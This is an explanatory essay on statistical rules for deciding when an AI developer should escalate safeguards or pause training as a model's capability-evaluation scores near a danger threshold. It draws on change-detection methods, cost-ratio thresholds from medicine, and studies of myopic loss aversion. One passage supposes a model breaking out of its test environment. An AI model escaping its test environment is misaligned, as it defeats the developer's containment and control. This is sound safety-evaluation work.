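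| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a rise | 2% | 10% | 48% | 39% | 60% | 91% | 94% | 99% |

These figures are easier to discuss than a total of 8.5 points. At checkpoint 3 the developer can say that a rise is about as likely as not, and at checkpoint 4 that it is somewhat less likely. But the probabilities depend on ρ. If the developer sets ρ to 2% instead of 10%, the probability at checkpoint 6 is about 60% instead of 91%, and the alarm moves from checkpoint 8 to checkpoint 9.

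A developer that wants to continue training could therefore delay the alarm by choosing a low ρ, so it should fix the value before the run. *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, by Karunamuni and Zhang, studies an empirical Bayes version of the rule, which estimates such quantities from data. A developer could estimate them from earlier training runs if it had enough similar ones.

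### Alarms with fewer assumptions

Both rules require knowing how scores behave before the change. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) removes most of that requirement by extending the betting method used to test a single checkpoint. With that method, an evaluator who started with $1 and bet throughout the run lost almost everything on early checkpoints. An e-detector instead adds a fresh $1 at every look.

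Suppose each success multiplies the money by 10/9 and each failure by 10/11. That is a fair bet for a model at 45% and a losing one for a weaker model. After *n* looks the evaluator has put in $*n*, so while the model is safe the expected total cannot exceed the expected number of looks. Shin and colleagues require this to hold whatever rule the evaluator uses to stop:

expected total when stopping ≤ expected number of looks before stopping

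If the alarm sounds when the total reaches $280, the left side is at least 280, so false alarms must be at least 280 looks apart on average. On the running scores, the total is $7.98 after checkpoint 3, $4.92 after checkpoint 4, $90 after checkpoint 7 and $825 after checkpoint 8, so the alarm sounds at checkpoint 8.

The guarantee holds even if scores are not normally distributed and looks are not independent, as long as 45% is an upper limit on the model's success rate on the tasks it is given. If those tasks are unusually easy, the guarantee no longer applies to the wider skill. Limits on the delay require more assumptions, such as that scores after the change are independent of those before it.

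Shin and colleagues tried the method on a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers. They looked for a rise in the average points margin from −1 or lower to above +1, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. Set to average at least 1,000 games between false alarms, the method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. A season has 82 games, so the method had many more results to use than a developer has during training.

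When the bets use a likelihood ratio, as they do here, adding up the money gives an older method, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) describes earlier findings that, when false alarms are rare, Page's rule detects a change faster if it happens at the start of monitoring, while Shiryaev-Roberts is faster if it happens long afterwards. Page's rule may therefore be the better choice when reinforcement learning begins with a model already near the threshold.

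### Averages and trend lines

A developer could also smooth the scores and compare the result with 50%. The table shows the average of the last three scores, and the value at the latest checkpoint of a straight line fitted to all scores so far.

| Checkpoint | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of last three | 47.0 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 49.0 | 49.7 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
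| Fitted line | 51.0 | 48.7 | 49.4 | 51.3 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 55.3 |

The average rises at every step and reaches 50% at checkpoint 8. Its standard error is 2 points instead of 3.5, but it lags the model by about one checkpoint, so if ability is rising by 5 points per checkpoint, the average is about 5 points too low.

A fitted line has no such lag if progress is steady, but it is unreliable with few scores. The first three scores lie exactly on a line that rises 4 points per checkpoint, which predicts 55% at checkpoint 4, but the actual score was 46%. By checkpoint 5, the estimated rise is 1.1 points per checkpoint with a standard error of 1.1, so the developer still can't rule out that the model has stopped improving. With all ten scores, the estimate is 1.2 points with a standard error of 0.4, and the line crosses 50% midway between checkpoints 5 and 6. If that line is right, Page's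 rule triggered at the third checkpoint after the crossing.

The three-score average and the fitted line both do badly when ability jumps. If a model scores 40% at seven checkpoints and 55% at the eighth, the average is 45%, the line gives 46%, and the running total in Page's rule has reached only 7.5 points. The plain crossing rule catches the jump at once, which is a reason to use a high single-score limit alongside Page's rule. An immediate alarm at 59.5% would almost never go off for a model at 45%, but would catch a jump to 65% about 96% of the time at the first checkpoint after the jump.

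Scores on long tasks can start rising much faster even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and its success rate per step starts at 90% and rises by one percentage point per checkpoint. Its success rate on the whole task is 12% at the first checkpoint, 23% at the fourth and 54% at the eighth. A straight line fitted to the first four scores reaches 50% at about checkpoint 11, three checkpoints after the model does.

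Measuring partial progress helps here, because reliability per step is much easier to extrapolate. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) reports that METR has scored difficult AI research tasks this way, by counting the subtasks a model completes. But partial credit does not help if a new training method or tool removes the obstacle that made every attempt fail. Bova and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has produced large, sudden jumps in narrow domains. They also warn that developers who anchor on past trends may predict a turning point much too late, even if their estimates have been accurate until then.

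Some jumps in score come from the test itself. In Madaan and colleagues' study, for example, a larger model suddenly learned to answer multiple-choice questions with letters. A developer cannot tell at first whether a jump comes from the test or from the capability, so it is safer to use forecasts to schedule the next evaluation earlier than to postpone it.

### How far apart the looks should be

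A delay of five looks could be five days or five months. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay's cost model converts looks into time:

time from change to alarm = interval × average looks − time from the last look to the change + testing time

Suppose tests start every ten days, each takes three days, and the change comes on average midway between the start of one test and the next. If the model moves from 45% to 50%, it sets off Page's alarm about 45 days after the change. Testing every five days shortens the delay to 24 days, but it also halves the average time between false alarms, from 2,800 days to 1,400.

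Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay choose the interval between samples in a factory by weighing the cost of sampling against the cost of defective goods made before anyone notices. They search for the sample size, interval and alarm level that best combine low cost with a short delay in detection. A developer can calculate the cost of a test fairly well, but not the harm from training a dangerous model for another ten days.

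It can, however, work out how much room to leave below the threshold. A clearance has to cover the model until the developer can act on the next result, by which time the model will have improved. The alert level, at which closer investigation starts, should therefore be below the threshold by a safety margin with two parts:

safety margin = expected growth before the next decision + allowance for measurement error

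Suppose a checkpoint scores *s* percent. With 95% confidence, its true rate is below *s* plus 1.645 standard errors. If that rate then rises by *g* points before the next decision, it stays below 50% as long as *s* + 1.645 standard errors + *g* is less than 50.

Suppose earlier runs suggest a gain of 1.2 points between looks. With 200 attempts per look, the error allowance is 1.645 × 3.54, or 5.8 points. Adding the expected gain makes the margin 7 points, which puts the alert level at 43%. Checkpoint 1 scores exactly 43%, so the closer investigation would start there. With 800 attempts per look, the margin would be 4.1 points and the alert level about 46%.

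The two parts of the margin, growth between tests and measurement noise, call for different remedies. Testing twice as often halves the growth between tests and reduces the margin from 7 points to 6.4. Doubling the attempts at each test instead reduces the noise, and the margin to 5.3. For the same total number of attempts, testing more often is better only if the model gains more than about 3.4 points between tests at the original interval.

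A margin based on expected growth offers little protection against a jump, because expected growth is an average. A cautious developer would instead use the largest gain seen between consecutive evaluations in earlier runs, and would also allow for training that continues while the evaluators work. If results arrive half an interval late, the growth allowance in the example rises from 1.2 to 1.8 points. The calculation also treats the score as an unbiased estimate of capability, so it needs a further allowance for weak elicitation, which lowers the score.

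### When the tests fall behind

More frequent looks are of little use if the tests are too easy to reveal what the model can now do. Bova and colleagues model this problem. They place danger on a single scale and give each level a test sensitivity, *r*, which measures how well the available tests detect ability at that level. The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level at which a test has detected it, so it can be too low but never too high. If a model has passed the threshold, the chance that the tests have revealed this is

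1 − e^(−*A*)

where *A* is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level.

In the paper's main example, danger ranges from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and a model's danger rises by one unit per period. The published results correspond to sensitivities of 2 for the stronger set of tests and 0.5 for the weaker one. The stronger set detects that a model has crossed the threshold after 0.5 periods on average. The weaker set has an 8% chance of never detecting the crossing, and takes about 1.5 periods when it does.

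Next they assume that nobody has built good tests for dangers above level 6, so sensitivity there falls to 0.1. The stronger set now misses the crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker set about 40%. The weaker set's average delay falls slightly, to 1.27 periods, but only because the average excludes the crossings it misses. A developer who looked only at this average would think the tests had improved.

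Competition can produce this gap. In another scenario, a developer invests heavily in tests at first, then cuts back as the pressure to release models grows. The early tests work well for a time, so the estimates look accurate. Then the models become too capable for the tests to measure well, and the estimates fall far below their actual capability just after the threshold.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests slightly above the level of current models and tests at the threshold. Evaluators' estimates fall further behind over time if they test only slightly above current models, while testing only at the threshold means they may not see models approaching it and so have little time to prepare.

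Bova and colleagues' model assumes that tests never give false positives and that a detected ability stays detected, so it leaves out the noise that Page's rule is meant to handle. Taking the highest result is reasonable under those assumptions, but on noisy scores it would produce many false alarms. They use invented numbers throughout, and explain that the sensitivity of real tests is difficult to infer from the pass rates that evaluators publish.

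## Weighing a false alarm against a missed crossing

The rules so far require the developer to choose an error rate or an alarm level, and the developer cannot make that choice from statistics alone. A developer who waits until a crossing is 95% certain is in effect treating a false alarm as much worse than a missed crossing. Assigning a number to the harm from each mistake makes that judgement explicit and lets the developer calculate a cutoff from it.

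### The cost-ratio rule

Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer carries on, the expected cost is *p* × *C*_miss. If it escalates, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*_false. Escalating is cheaper on average when

*p* > *C*_false/(*C*_false + *C*_miss)

The loss from a false alarm or a miss is how much worse the outcome is than under the right decision. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent 21 units of harm if the model has crossed the capability threshold. The loss is then 1 unit for a false alarm and 20 for a miss (21 units of harm minus the 1 unit saved on safeguards). The developer should therefore escalate when the probability of a crossing is above 1/(1 + 20), or about 4.8%.

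The rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer proposed it in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues report in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that doctors have not used it widely, and they warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the harms. A developer could make this mistake too. If only one crossing in a hundred would lead to a theft, that 1% belongs in the expected harm of a miss, and using it to lower *p* as well would count it twice.

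At checkpoint 5 the model scored 49%, with 98 successes and 102 failures. Suppose that before the test the developer thought there was a 20% chance that the true rate was 55% and an 80% chance that it was 45%. The prior odds of a crossing are then 0.25. The likelihood ratio is (11/9)^−4, or 0.45, which lowers the odds to 0.11 and the probability of a crossing to about 10%. That is still twice the cutoff, so the developer should escalate even though the score is below the threshold.

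The next table shows the lowest score that calls for escalation, for different priors and cost ratios.

| Prior probability of a crossing | Costs equal (act above 50%) | Miss 5 times as costly (17%) | Miss 20 times as costly (4.8%) | Miss 100 times as costly (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| 20% | 52% | 50% | 48% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 48% | 46.5% | 44.5% |

The right decision rule depends only on the prior odds of a crossing multiplied by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The plain crossing rule is right when the two errors are equally bad and a crossing is as likely as not. It is also right when a miss is 5 times as bad and the prior probability of a crossing is 20%.

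A less informative test requires more caution. If the 200 attempts consist of five at each of 40 tasks, a score of 49% leaves the probability of a crossing at about 15% instead of 10%, and the developer can continue only if the score is below about 45%.

The rule also sets the alarm level for Shiryaev's method, which updates the probability of a rise after every score. An alarm at 95% makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound at 4.8%, which moves it from checkpoint 8 to checkpoint 2 in the running example.

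Kaur uses the same rule to calculate how much evidence a clean result must provide. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. A clean result must then raise the odds that the model is safe by a factor of 100. If unsafe models respond harmfully to 1% of prompts and safe models to half as many, that takes 915 prompts without a harmful response. If the rate for unsafe models is 0.01%, and the rate for safe models is still half that, it takes 92,097.

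### What each mistake costs

A false alarm delays the model and whatever good it would have done. It can interrupt safety research that needs the newest model, and it may make staff slower to believe the next alarm. A developer that pauses may also fall behind less careful rivals.

A missed crossing leaves a dangerous model with weak protection against theft, misuse and damage it may do during training. Each of these harms is uncertain even after a crossing, so the expected harm from a miss is an average over many possible outcomes, most of them harmless and a few disastrous.

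The harm from either error depends partly on how soon the developer can revise its decision. If the next evaluation is in ten days, a missed crossing means ten days of exposure, and a false alarm means ten days of inconvenience if the developer can lift the added safeguards then. Some harm lasts beyond the next evaluation, however, such as the theft of model weights, which the developer cannot reverse.

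The ratio also depends on whose losses count. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that may not bear all the harm its technology does to others. If society loses 20 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm, but the developer bears only a tenth of the loss from a miss, the developer's cutoff is 33% instead of 4.8%. Different groups may also tolerate one error more readily than the other, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes about thresholds that would trigger outside audits.

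### The dangers of overreacting

The most serious argument against escalating on weak evidence is that it could increase the total risk. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. On this view, rivals would recreate part of the danger that a pause removes, so *C*_miss is smaller and *C*_false larger than they appear when a developer considers only its own models.

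A pause may also add little safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having the current one. A pause prevents only the first, and its lasting value depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's main scenario, a developer that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months. If that research were half as productive, each halving would take almost six months. Gan took many of the scenario's inputs from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured this productivity.

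Severe consequences can also bias how people interpret the evidence. If a reported crossing would stop the company's main project, the people interpreting an ambiguous 51% have a strong reason to conclude that it does not count as a crossing.

### The dangers of waiting

The case for acting early depends on which decisions a developer can reverse. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat scaling up a technology as irreversible, while waiting can reveal whether it is dangerous. Holding back therefore has option value, because the developer can still go ahead later, although the benefits arrive later too. A developer that keeps training after an uncertain result may lose the chance to protect the model before someone steals it.

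The argument that rivals will go ahead anyway is also too permissive, because every developer can use it to excuse any level of danger. In the racing model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hurt all the competitors, whoever caused it. The risk therefore cancels out of each competitor's decision about when to deploy, and making the catastrophe worse does not slow the race.

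Rivals' choices are also not entirely fixed. In the LessWrong forum discussion *responsible scaling policy v3*, one critic objected to Anthropic's decision to drop its implied commitment to pause unilaterally. The critic argued that leading developers can help create the political will for a wider pause by saying publicly that it is possible and desirable.

The argument about rivals is strongest against a long pause by one company. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country's closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted, though competing companies in one country may be only a few months apart. The argument barely applies to a week of retesting or a limit on which employees can use a checkpoint, because neither gives a rival much time.

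### Choosing a ratio without good estimates

A sceptic can object that nobody knows how bad each error would be, so the 4.8% is false precision. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) concede much of this in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, noting that there is little data from past incidents, the worst outcomes are rare, and nobody has thought of some of the dangers. They also warn that a company can exploit the uncertainty to produce a conveniently low estimate.

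But refusing to estimate the costs does not avoid the judgement. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make these trade-offs implicitly when they decide what to develop and release. In the running example, with a 20% prior, each cutoff implies a range of cost ratios:

- Escalating only at 56.5%, as the crossing test requires, treats a false alarm as 31 to 46 times as costly as a miss.
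- Escalating at 50% treats a miss as 4 to 6 times as costly as a false alarm.
- Clearing a checkpoint only at 43.5% or less treats a miss as roughly 500 to 740 times as costly.

A developer that finds the first ratio absurd has learned something about its rule without estimating anything exactly.

Many decisions do not need an exact ratio either. With the same prior, the 43% score at checkpoint 1 justifies escalation only if a miss is more than 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm. The 53% score at checkpoint 8 justifies it unless a false alarm is almost three times as bad as a miss. At checkpoint 5 the break-even ratio is about 9, so the developer only has to decide whether a miss is more or less than 9 times as bad as a false alarm.

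Rough estimates are possible for some harms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks each scenario into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. It estimates these for a world with little or no AI, then uses evidence such as benchmark scores to estimate how AI changes them. Simulations then give a range of total harm. Only one expert reviews each baseline model, so such a range is better for ruling out extreme ratios than for choosing between ratios of 15 and 20.

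When even rough probabilities are unavailable, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which would justify regulating AI against the worst case without conclusive evidence. The principle supports leaning towards escalation but doesn't provide a cutoff. It is also less helpful if a pause might itself cause a catastrophe by giving a careless rival the lead.

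Intuition may be a poor substitute for calculating a threshold. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of when doctors should treat suspected tuberculosis. The calculated thresholds were mostly a 2–3% probability of tuberculosis, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. One explanation is that doctors weigh a death caused by unnecessary treatment more heavily than one caused by withholding it. Developers may have the same bias, because they would cause a needless pause themselves, while someone else would commit a theft. The doctors may also have had good reasons that the calculations left out, such as scarce resources.

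Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk estimates to inform decisions, not determine them, and mainly to set capability thresholds. For a developer with noisy scores, the most useful step is to write down, before the run, a range of ratios for how bad a missed crossing is relative to a false alarm. Choosing the ratio after seeing a 51% result would let the developer justify either decision.

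### Several responses, each with its own trigger

A developer rarely has to choose between pausing training and doing nothing. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy. Similarly, a developer can restrict access on slight evidence and require much more before pausing training.

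A developer should take a further step when *p* times the extra harm it would prevent exceeds its extra cost. This is the cost-ratio rule again, with the step's cost as *C*_false and the harm prevented minus that cost as *C*_miss:

trigger = extra cost/extra harm prevented after a crossing

The figures below are invented. They assume that an unprotected crossing does 100 units of harm on average before the next decision.

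| Step | Extra cost | Extra harm prevented | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict and log staff access | 0.5 | 25 | 2% |
| Tighten security around the weights | 3 | 30 | 10% |
| Pause training | 20 | 40 | 50% |

If the developer starts from a 20% prior at every checkpoint and ignores the earlier scores, the ten results call for these responses:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
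|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a crossing | 0.1% | 2% | 36% | 1% | 10% | 55% | 5% | 74% | 86% | 99% |
| Strongest step justified | None | Access | Security | None | Security | Pause | Access | Pause | Pause | Pause |

If the three steps came as one package, it would cost 23.5 units, prevent 95 and have a trigger of 25%. The developer would then do nothing at checkpoint 2 and pause at checkpoint 3. With separate steps, the developer starts acting earlier but does not pause until checkpoint 6.

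The order of the steps depends on the danger. If the worry is that the model will break out of its test environment, limiting which employees can use it prevents little harm. A pause prevents a larger share of the harm in this case, so the developer should pause at a lower probability of a crossing. If a pause prevented 80 units of harm instead of 40, the developer should pause when that probability reaches 25%.

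Precautions that are easy to apply and reverse can start on the day of the score and run while evaluators retest. They reduce the potential harm during the retest, so the developer has time for a better one. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, describes a similar approach over a longer period. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the evidence did not show that the risk was high. It added safeguards as a precaution and found the costs reasonable, though it warned that stronger safeguards might not be feasible for one company alone.

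### When another test is worth running

A test has value only if its result could change the decision, a principle that *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states for medical tests. de Rooij and colleagues give formulas for the two probabilities between which testing makes sense. If *F* is the chance that the test flags a harmless model and *D* the chance that it flags a dangerous one, those probabilities are

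lower limit = *F* × *C*_false/(*F* × *C*_false + *D* × *C*_miss)

upper limit = (1 − *F*) × *C*_false/((1 − *F*) × *C*_false + (1 − *D*) × *C*_miss)

Assume again that there is only one possible response and that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Another 200 attempts with a cutoff of 50% would flag a model with a true success rate of 45% about 9% of the time, and one with a true rate of 55% about 93% of the time. Retesting is then useful only if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is between about 0.5% and 40%. Below that range even a high score would not justify escalation, and above it even a low score would not justify carrying on. Checkpoint 1 therefore needs no second test, checkpoints 6, 8, 9 and 10 should be escalated at once, and the other five are worth retesting first.

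Retesting before deciding can greatly reduce the expected cost. At checkpoint 5, the alarm is probably false, so escalating immediately has an expected cost of 0.90 times the cost of a false alarm. Carrying on has an expected cost of 2.01 times that amount. If the evaluators first run another 200 attempts and the developer applies the cost-ratio rule to all 400, the expected cost falls to about 0.20, so the retest is worth about 0.7 of a false alarm. If a needless escalation would cost $10 million, the developer should be willing to pay up to about $7 million for the test, minus the expected harm while it waits for the result.

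At checkpoint 10, the same retest would reverse the decision only if it came out at 40.5% or lower. The chance of that is about 0.2%, so asking for more evidence mostly adds delay.

### A two-stage rule

Developers can build the retest into the plan. Suppose a score of 45% or more on the usual 200 attempts triggers an alert. The evaluators then run 800 fresh attempts, and the developer escalates if the model scores 47% or more on those. A model with a true rate of 50% has a 93% chance of triggering the alert and a 96% chance of reaching 47% on the retest, so the developer would escalate about 89% of the time.

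| True rate | Plain crossing rule escalates | Two-stage rule escalates | Average attempts, two-stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Under 1% | Almost never | 270 |
| 45% | 9% | 7% | 620 |
| 47% | 22% | 38% | 790 |
| 50% | 53% | 89% | 945 |
| 53% | 82% | 99% | 990 |

The two-stage rule is much better at catching models at the threshold, and it avoids most of the extra testing when a model is far below it. It also escalates more often when a model is at 47%. Those escalations are false alarms by the strict definition, but they may be welcome if the model is improving.

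The second cutoff is at 47% because a cutoff at the 50% threshold would miss about half of the models exactly at that threshold, however many attempts the evaluators ran. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, prove a similar result for manufacturing. With a large sample, a process whose true quality is exactly at the approval cutoff passes about half the time. More data narrows the range of models for which the decision is close to a coin toss, but that range stays centred on the cutoff, so a developer can move the cutoff to where such decisions do less harm.

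In the running example, every checkpoint except the first triggers the alert. If the true rate follows the straight line fitted to the ten scores, that rate is about 46% at checkpoint 2, 47% at checkpoint 3 and 48% at checkpoint 4. The retests would then have about a 92% chance of causing an escalation by checkpoint 4, before the line reaches 50%.

These figures assume independent attempts, so the evaluators should prepare extra tasks before the run begins instead of retesting on the same 40.

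A shortage of good tests can also delay the second stage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a two-stage rule from the AI company Magic that allows for this delay. If a model exceeds set scores on ordinary benchmarks, the company starts its dangerous-capability evaluations. If those evaluations are not ready, it halts further development until they are.

### Stepping down

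At checkpoint 4 the score falls to 46%, and a developer that judges each score separately would remove every safeguard it added at checkpoint 3, then have to put them back at checkpoint 5. Developers have several reasons to require stronger evidence for removing safeguards than for adding them.

Keeping safeguards usually costs less than introducing them. If setup accounts for half of the 1 unit in the first example, keeping them costs only 0.5. The cutoff for relaxing them is then 0.5/21, so the developer should escalate when the probability of a crossing is above 4.8% but relax only when it is below 2.4%.

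A lower score after an alarm is weak evidence that the alarm was false. A model that stays at exactly 50% has a 47% chance of scoring below 50% at the next look. The new checkpoint comes from further training of the old one, so the developer should start from the 36% probability of a crossing it had after checkpoint 3 instead of going back to 20%. If all 400 attempts were independent and the two checkpoints equally capable, the 46% score would reduce that probability to about 2.2%, just low enough to relax the safeguards. But if both scores came from the same 40 tasks, the probability would be about 12%, and the developer should keep the safeguards.

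A false alarm is also easier to correct than a missed crossing. The developer can lift needless safeguards after the next evaluation, but it cannot recover weights stolen after it relaxed security too soon. Most people in the company will also be glad to have the safeguards removed, so if the rule for removing them is loose, they may be tempted to repeat the tests until they get a score that meets it.

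A workable rule is to relax precautions only after two checkpoints in a row score below 47% on 800 attempts each. If the results are independent, a model whose true success rate stays at 50% would score below 47% both times about 0.2% of the time, and one that stays at 45% would do so about 75% of the time. The developer could make an exception if evaluators find a specific fault that explains the original alarm, such as leaked answers, and the same checkpoint scores low on the repaired test.

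Strict rules for stepping down make every false alarm last longer. If an escalation at checkpoint 3 had to stay in place for six intervals, a false alarm would do six units of harm instead of one. Waiting for the next look would still risk only one interval of exposure, so the trigger would rise from 4.8% to 6/26, or 23%. A developer that wants to act on early, weak evidence therefore needs first steps it can tolerate leaving in place.

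## How frequent results affect the people who decide

A cutoff from the cost-ratio rule only helps if leaders apply it consistently, which is hard when noisy results keep arriving. Investors face a similar problem, since they also watch fluctuating results and repeatedly decide whether to stay invested. Economists have mostly found that people who see results more often take less risk. An AI developer could therefore pause too often or too rarely, depending on whether its leaders see continuing or pausing as the risky choice.

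### Myopic loss aversion

The research began with the question of why anyone would hold short-term government bills. Since 1926, American shares had returned about 7% a year after inflation, while the bills had returned less than 1%. Ordinary caution doesn't explain the choice, because an investor cautious enough to hold the bills would value an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 at only $51,209.

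Benartzi and Thaler (1995), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, explained the gap by two tendencies that they together called myopic loss aversion. People are loss averse, meaning that a loss typically hurts about twice as much as an equal gain pleases. They also judge investments over short periods, even when the money is for a distant retirement.

Their main illustration is a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague, with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would gladly take 100 such bets. If losses count 2.5 times as much as gains, the value of one bet is

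0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 100 = −25

and the value of two bets judged by their combined result is

0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 2.5 × 200 = +25

Two bets are more attractive than one because a win in one often covers a loss in the other. This is true only if the bettor doesn't watch the bets one at a time, because he would then feel each loss separately.

Benartzi and Thaler distinguish an investor's planning horizon from the evaluation period, the time over which the investor adds up gains and losses. Someone saving for retirement in 30 years who reacts to a quarterly letter from the fund has a 30-year horizon but a three-month evaluation period. Using standard estimates of loss aversion, they calculated that shares and bonds would be equally attractive to someone with an evaluation period of about a year. The figure is plausible, but they acknowledged that it could not prove their explanation.

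### The standard experiment

In *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, Gneezy and Potters (1997) tested the idea with a bet that many later researchers copied. In each of nine rounds, students received some money and chose how much of it to stake. They had a one-third chance of winning 2.5 times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. One group chose a stake and saw the result every round, while the other chose a stake for three rounds at a time and then saw the three results together.

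A $1 stake gains about 17 cents on average. For someone who weighs losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains, its value is (1/3) × 2.50 − (2/3) × 1.50, or about −17 cents, so they would refuse it. Three such stakes judged together have four possible results:

| Wins in three rounds | Probability | Total gain or loss | Value when losses count 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/27 | +$7.50 | +7.50 |
| 2 | 6/27 | +$4.00 | +4.00 |
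| 1 | 12/27 | +$0.50 | +0.50 |
| 0 | 8/27 | −$3.00 | −4.50 |
| Average | | +$0.50 | +0.06 |

The same person would accept the three bets together. One win covers two losses, so the chance of seeing a loss falls from 67% to 30%. Only people who weigh losses between 1.25 and about 1.56 times as heavily as gains would refuse a single bet but accept the three combined. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily would refuse both offers but dislike the combined one less.

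The students who saw every result staked about 50% of their money on average, and those who saw three at a time staked about 67%.

### Traders and failed replications

*Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (Haigh and List, 2005) found that traders from the Chicago Board of Trade showed myopic loss aversion more strongly than students did. *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment* (Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters, 2003) found that risky assets sold for higher prices in an experimental market when participants saw results less often and had less freedom to change their holdings.

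These findings leave open whether people become cautious because they see results often or because they can act on them often. Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, varied only how often people saw prices. They invited professional currency traders to try a new trading platform for two weeks, without revealing that it was an experiment. One group saw prices update every second and the other every four hours, but everyone could trade at any time.

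By the last two days, the traders with frequent updates held 27.4% of their portfolios in the risky fund, compared with 36.4% for the others. The traders with infrequent updates also made 53% more profit. The gap in holdings took about a week to appear, probably because traders had to learn how the fund behaved. It did not clearly vary with years of trading experience.

The profit figure calls for some caution. Larson and colleagues designed the fund to rise on average, so people who held more of it tended to earn more. One exceptional week also pushed the fund's average return to 236%. The final comparison covered only 151 of the 342 people who had signed up, partly because 35% never logged in.

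Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2017) mounted a larger challenge, paying participants more than $200,000 in total. In their main study, people invested in four real funds for a year and saw returns either weekly or every six months. Those who saw returns less often did not take more risk. A second experiment was closer to the original bet, but a win earned 25%, a loss cost 10%, and money carried over from round to round. They again found no significant effect and suspected that earlier findings depended on the unrealistic risk of losing the whole stake.

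*The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2024) reports a later, much larger test with 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria. The test repeated the original bet and changed its features separately or in combination. In all six versions, students who decided and saw results once every three rounds invested more. The last column shows each difference divided by the spread between individuals, a common way to compare studies.

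| Gain or loss on the stake | Rounds | Does money carry over? | Extra share invested (percentage points) | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +250% or −100% | 9 | No | 11.5 | 0.45 |
| +230% or −90% | 9 | No | 9.9 | 0.36 |
| +25% or −10% | 9 | No | 7.2 | 0.27 |
| +25% or −10% | 30 | No | 7.6 | 0.29 |
| +25% or −10% | 9 | Yes | 7.8 | 0.28 |
| +25% or −10% | 30 | Yes | 12.0 | 0.42 |

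The fifth version closely matches the second experiment of Beshears and colleagues, which had about 40 people in each group and found a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. If the true difference were 0.28, a comparison of two groups that size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Schwaiger and colleagues therefore consider that result a false negative. Beshears was the editor who accepted their paper for the journal *Management Science*.

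The null result from the year-long study is harder to dismiss. The study differed from the standard experiment in many ways, including its real funds, long gaps between decisions and older, non-student participants, and nobody has isolated which of these differences mattered. It also resembles a training run more closely than a ten-minute game does.

Estimates of the effect have also shrunk since 1997. Schwaiger and colleagues put the original difference at 0.64 standard deviations and the one in Haigh and List's experiment at 0.40. A 2021 study of 937 online workers found a difference of only 0.15, and the original result appeared only among the more attentive workers. Frequent results probably do make people more cautious in simple repeated bets, reducing the share of their money they invest by roughly 7 to 12 percentage points.

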